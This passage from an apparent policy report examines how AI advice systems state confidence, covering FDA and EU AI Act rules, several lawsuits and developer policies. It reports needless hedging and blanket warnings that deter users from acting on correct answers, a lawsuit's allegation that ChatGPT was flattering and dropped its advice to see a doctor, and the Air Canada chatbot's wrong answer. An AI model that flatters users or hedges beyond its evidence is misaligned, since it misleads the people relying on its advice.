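Having many clients doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose an AI tells 1,000 people that a fund has a 90% chance of beating a savings account over five years. If the stock market crashes, the advice may fail for all of them at once, so a firm would learn little more from them than from one client. The Basel Committee recognized a similar difficulty with its backtest, which assumes that each day's result is independent of the others. The committee allowed regulators to make a rare exception when one market upheaval caused many excess losses.

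Factual answers are much easier to test. If an AI reports a company's revenue or the fee on a fund, someone can check the answer against official documents the same day. A firm could record 250 independent answers that the AI marked as 90% certain and expect about 25 errors if the AI's confidence was accurate. Fifty errors would show that the AI was overconfident, and five that it was underconfident.

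Such a test would reveal excessive caution much faster than a bank's backtest. Even if a bank's VaR is accurate, there is an 8% chance that no loss will exceed it in a year, so a year without such a loss is only weak evidence that the bank overstates its risk. That chance falls below 1% only over two years. But the test works only if firms record stated confidence and check the answers clients ignored as well as those they used.

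## What do regulators and AI developers require when advice may be overconfident?

None of the rules and cases described here requires an AI to state less confidence than its evidence supports. Regulators in the United States and the EU mainly want companies to measure how accurate their products are, describe them truthfully and let users judge the output. OpenAI and Anthropic also have policies for individual answers, which ask models to express confidence accurately rather than understate it. The law may still encourage needless doubt, because it is much easier to sue over a wrong answer than over a right one that sounded unsure.

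### Four kinds of requirement

| What the rule requires | Where it appears | What it means for a designer who lowers every confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of accuracy | Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act | The declared accuracy must still match the test results |
| A user who can judge the advice | US guidance on medical software, Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The user would probably need to know about the deduction |
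| Truthful claims about the product | US consumer protection law | The company mustn't present the lowered figures as measured ones |
| A set level of caution in each answer | None of the rules described here | Nothing requires the deduction |

Suppose a company sells a symptom checker that is right 90% of the time. A rule against untruthful claims forbids the company from advertising 99% accuracy. A disclosure rule requires it to share the test results with hospitals that buy the product, and a third rule requires the software to give doctors the reasons for a diagnosis so they can judge it. None of these rules determines whether the checker should report 90% or 80% confidence when it describes a rash as harmless.

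### When medical software escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products qualify. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January. It isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

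- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, who have the training to check it, so software that advises patients can't qualify. The FDA regards software for patients as a device, although it doesn't enforce its device rules for some products it considers low-risk.

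To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they built and tested the software, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should also show what is known and unknown, such as missing or unexpected data. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic, but the patient's record contains no recent kidney test. The doctor can learn what to find out from a note about the missing test, but not from a drop in confidence from 90% to 80%. The FDA doesn't ask for a confidence figure, and a low one wouldn't make up for failing to give the reasons for a recommendation.

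Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may not be regulated as a device, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours still is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January version, notes that the FDA left it unclear when a decision counts as time-critical. The principle is consistent with the earlier calculation that a prompt to verify is useful only if verifying takes little time and effort. When verifying takes too much, the FDA regulates the software rather than making it sound less certain.

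### Over-reliance in the FDA's guidance

The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt them.

An error of omission differs from a false negative in the sense used here. It occurs when a doctor trusts the software too much, for example by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alarm. The FDA's definition doesn't cover a doctor who trusts the software too little and dismisses a correct alarm. The guidance does recommend putting the most important information first to avoid overload, which may help keep doctors from ignoring warnings, but it doesn't discuss advice that sounds less certain than it should.

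The FDA has become more willing to let software give a single answer. According to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, the 2022 guidance warned that automation bias may occur when software presents one solution instead of a list of options. The 2026 guidance still treats a specific output or directive as a reason to regulate, but the FDA won't enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation.

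The change removes one reason for developers to overstate doubt. If a patient almost certainly has pneumonia, a list of five possible illnesses without probabilities makes the diagnosis look more doubtful than it is. Under the new guidance, software can name only the pneumonia if the alternatives are "highly improbable". But a developer whose model is overconfident may also think that only one option is appropriate. The main protection is then the doctor's ability to review the reasons for the diagnosis.

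### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include those for prioritizing emergency patients, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges interpret the law. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a rash, a tenancy or a pension.

Three of the Act's articles bear on confidence:

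- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances that could affect it.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article sets no minimum percentage.

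Suppose a system for prioritizing emergency patients is right 92% of the time in tests, and its provider subtracts ten points from the confidence shown with each answer. The instructions must still give the accuracy as 92%. Staff would need to know about the deduction to interpret the confidence figures correctly, so Article 14 seems to weigh against hiding it. No court has tested this interpretation, because the three articles don't apply yet.

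Disclosing accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal overconfidence either. A system that is right 92% of the time could state 99% confidence in every answer. The articles allow a provider to publish a measure of calibration but don't specifically require one.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* reports that stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in products that EU safety law covers from 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, which could still specify how to measure accuracy.

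### Was the fault in the marketing, the answer or the design?

| Case | Where the alleged fault lay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission and DoNotPay (final order 2025) | Marketing | $193,000 in redress and limits on future claims |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies (2024) | Marketing | Settlement on how the company describes its accuracy |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | One wrong answer | C$812.02 for the customer |
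| Eight states and OpenAI (October 2026) | Mainly marketing, also design | Undecided |

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order prohibits the company from claiming that it does without evidence, and the FTC also made it notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

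During the public consultation on the DoNotPay order, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to make the company warn users that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The FTC (2025) declined, explaining that the order aimed at the "core deceptive conduct", which was overstating what the service could do. It also refused another group's request for compulsory audits. The FTC evidently considered a ban on unsupported claims sufficient in this case, but the decision doesn't rule out requiring warnings or audits in others.

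That ban also covers claims about how well the service performs. If a stated confidence of 90% counts as such a claim, DoNotPay would need evidence that about nine in ten answers given with that confidence are right. The order doesn't settle whether it counts, but a company that checked its stated confidence against results would be in a better position than one that subtracted ten points from it.

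At least four large Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies that summarizes patients' records for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain in its advertising how it defines its accuracy measures, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces denied wrongdoing to the HIPAA Journal and said it believed its figure was accurate.

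To support a claim that the severe error rate is less than 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. If they find none in n summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Hospitals also can't judge the figure without knowing what counts as severe and whether the rate refers to summaries, sentences or patients.

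### An airline's chatbot and its wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the fault was a specific wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy excluded applications after travel.

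In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, or failing to take reasonable care to give accurate information. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer.

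This last finding might have been different if the chatbot's answer had included a specific warning, such as "I'm not sure this applies after you travel, so confirm it before you book". Moffatt would then have found it harder to show reasonable reliance. It is less clear whether a general notice at the bottom of the page would have had the same effect. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't submit them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether they protected the airline. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts.

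### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and encouragement of suicide and violence, and they give particular attention to children.

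So the states mainly fault OpenAI's marketing, and they cite the harmful answers as evidence that the marketing was false. They also criticize the design, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa also complains of inadequate warnings and restrictions.

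OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company responded by pointing to its existing protections for children and offering to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The states want financial penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Such an order could go further than the DoNotPay settlement and affect the answers themselves. Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, could also push OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including defective design and failure to warn.

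A private suit from July 2026 deals more directly with confidence. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, diagnosed a man with a nervous-system disorder, gave him a recovery plan and convinced him he didn't need medical care. It partly blames the model's flattery and "authoritative tone". According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor but dropped this advice in later conversations, and that its flawed advice delayed his care for a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs.

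If that account is accurate, the alleged faults are in both the answers and the design. Lowering the model's stated confidence by ten points would have helped little, because the man needed the model to repeat its advice to see a doctor as his symptoms continued.

### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking gives a model a reason to hedge when it may be wrong, but also a reason not to hedge when it is probably right.

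How cautious the model should be depends on how far apart these outcomes are, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose they score 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3, from best to worst. The model then does best by abstaining when its chance of being right is below 67%, hedging between 67% and 80%, and answering plainly above 80%. If a confident wrong answer scores −9 instead, the ranking is the same, but the model should hedge between 67% and 94%.

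Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. They treat high stakes as a reason to mention doubt, but also discourage excessive hedging and disclaimers. By default, a model should express doubt in ordinary language and give a percentage only if the user asks for one.

Hedging more when the stakes are high can blur the distinction between an honest estimate and a strict threshold for acting. If a model hedges a medical answer that is 90% likely to be right but plainly states an equally reliable answer about film history, the user can't tell whether the hedge reflects weaker evidence or higher stakes. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that many users would disregard the hedged answer. A model could avoid the confusion by writing "I'm about 90% sure, but check with a pharmacist because a mistake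 could be dangerous".

Anthropic's policy opposes conservative confidence more directly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company asks the model to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The company also regards needless caveats as a fault and unhelpful answers as having real downsides. A designer who followed this policy couldn't subtract ten points from an accurate estimate, however serious an error would be. The honesty objection leads to the same conclusion.

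Models don't always follow these policies. In the tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely declined factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, although GPT-6 Astra declined them far more often.

Both companies also restrict how customers may use their models for professional advice. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. If a business uses Claude to advise consumers on matters such as health, law and finance, Anthropic requires it to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that it uses AI.

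These rules determine who must check the advice but don't address how certain it should sound. They make sense for a clinic that employs doctors, but they don't provide a doctor to check what a chatbot tells someone at home. OpenAI itself offers ChatGPT Health for such questions, so accurate confidence matters most when no professional checks the answer.

### Does one-sided liability encourage blanket warnings?

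None of these cases was about someone who lost money or health by ignoring good advice. Suppose Air Canada had allowed refunds after travel, but its chatbot had told Moffatt this was doubtful. Moffatt might have given up and lost the same C$650.88 in fares. Most people in that position would never know they had lost anything. To win damages, Moffatt would have had to discover the real policy, show that the doubt was misleading and prove that a more confident answer would have led to a refund claim.

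The tax example shows how this can affect a company's incentives. A right claim gains the user £100 and a wrong one loses £900. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the relief and 950 get the right answer. If all 1,000 act on their answers, they gain £50,000 in total. The company then adds a warning to every answer, and 200 people decide not to act, whether their answer was right or wrong. Ten of them avoid a £900 loss and 190 miss a £100 gain, so users as a group are £10,000 worse off.

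If the company has to compensate users for a tenth of their losses, the warning saves it £900. The company therefore saves money overall unless each deterred user costs it more than £4.50 in lost business. If the company had to compensate users in full for both losses and missed gains, the warning would save it £9,000 but cost it £19,000, so it would have no financial reason to add the warning.

But a company that is liable only for errors would still benefit more from warnings on only the doubtful answers. Suppose it could pick out 100 answers that included 30 of the 50 errors, and users ignored only those 100. Users would be £20,000 better off than with no warnings, and the company would save £2,700, three times as much as with the blanket warning.

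If courts instead accepted a blanket warning as a complete defence, it would remove the company's entire liability of £4,500, including liability to people who ignored the warning and acted on a wrong answer. It would also be cheaper than finding out which answers were doubtful. So the company's incentive to use blanket warnings depends partly on how much weight courts give them.

The cases so far give companies different incentives. A company can avoid a dispute like the one over DoNotPay by making more modest claims in its advertising, without changing its product's answers. The tribunal's reasoning in *Moffatt* favors accuracy over general instructions to check elsewhere, whereas a claim for failure to warn gives a company a reason to add more warnings. The Winters suit could help show whether a warning early in a conversation protects a company from liability for what its chatbot tells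 the user later.

Liability could also discourage companies from publishing accuracy figures. Texas acted against Pieces over an error rate that the company had chosen to advertise, and a company that publishes no figure avoids that risk. This may be one reason Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, although developers may just not consider such results important. The AI Act will require accuracy disclosure for high-risk systems, but that requirement won't cover most everyday questions to chatbots about health, law and money.
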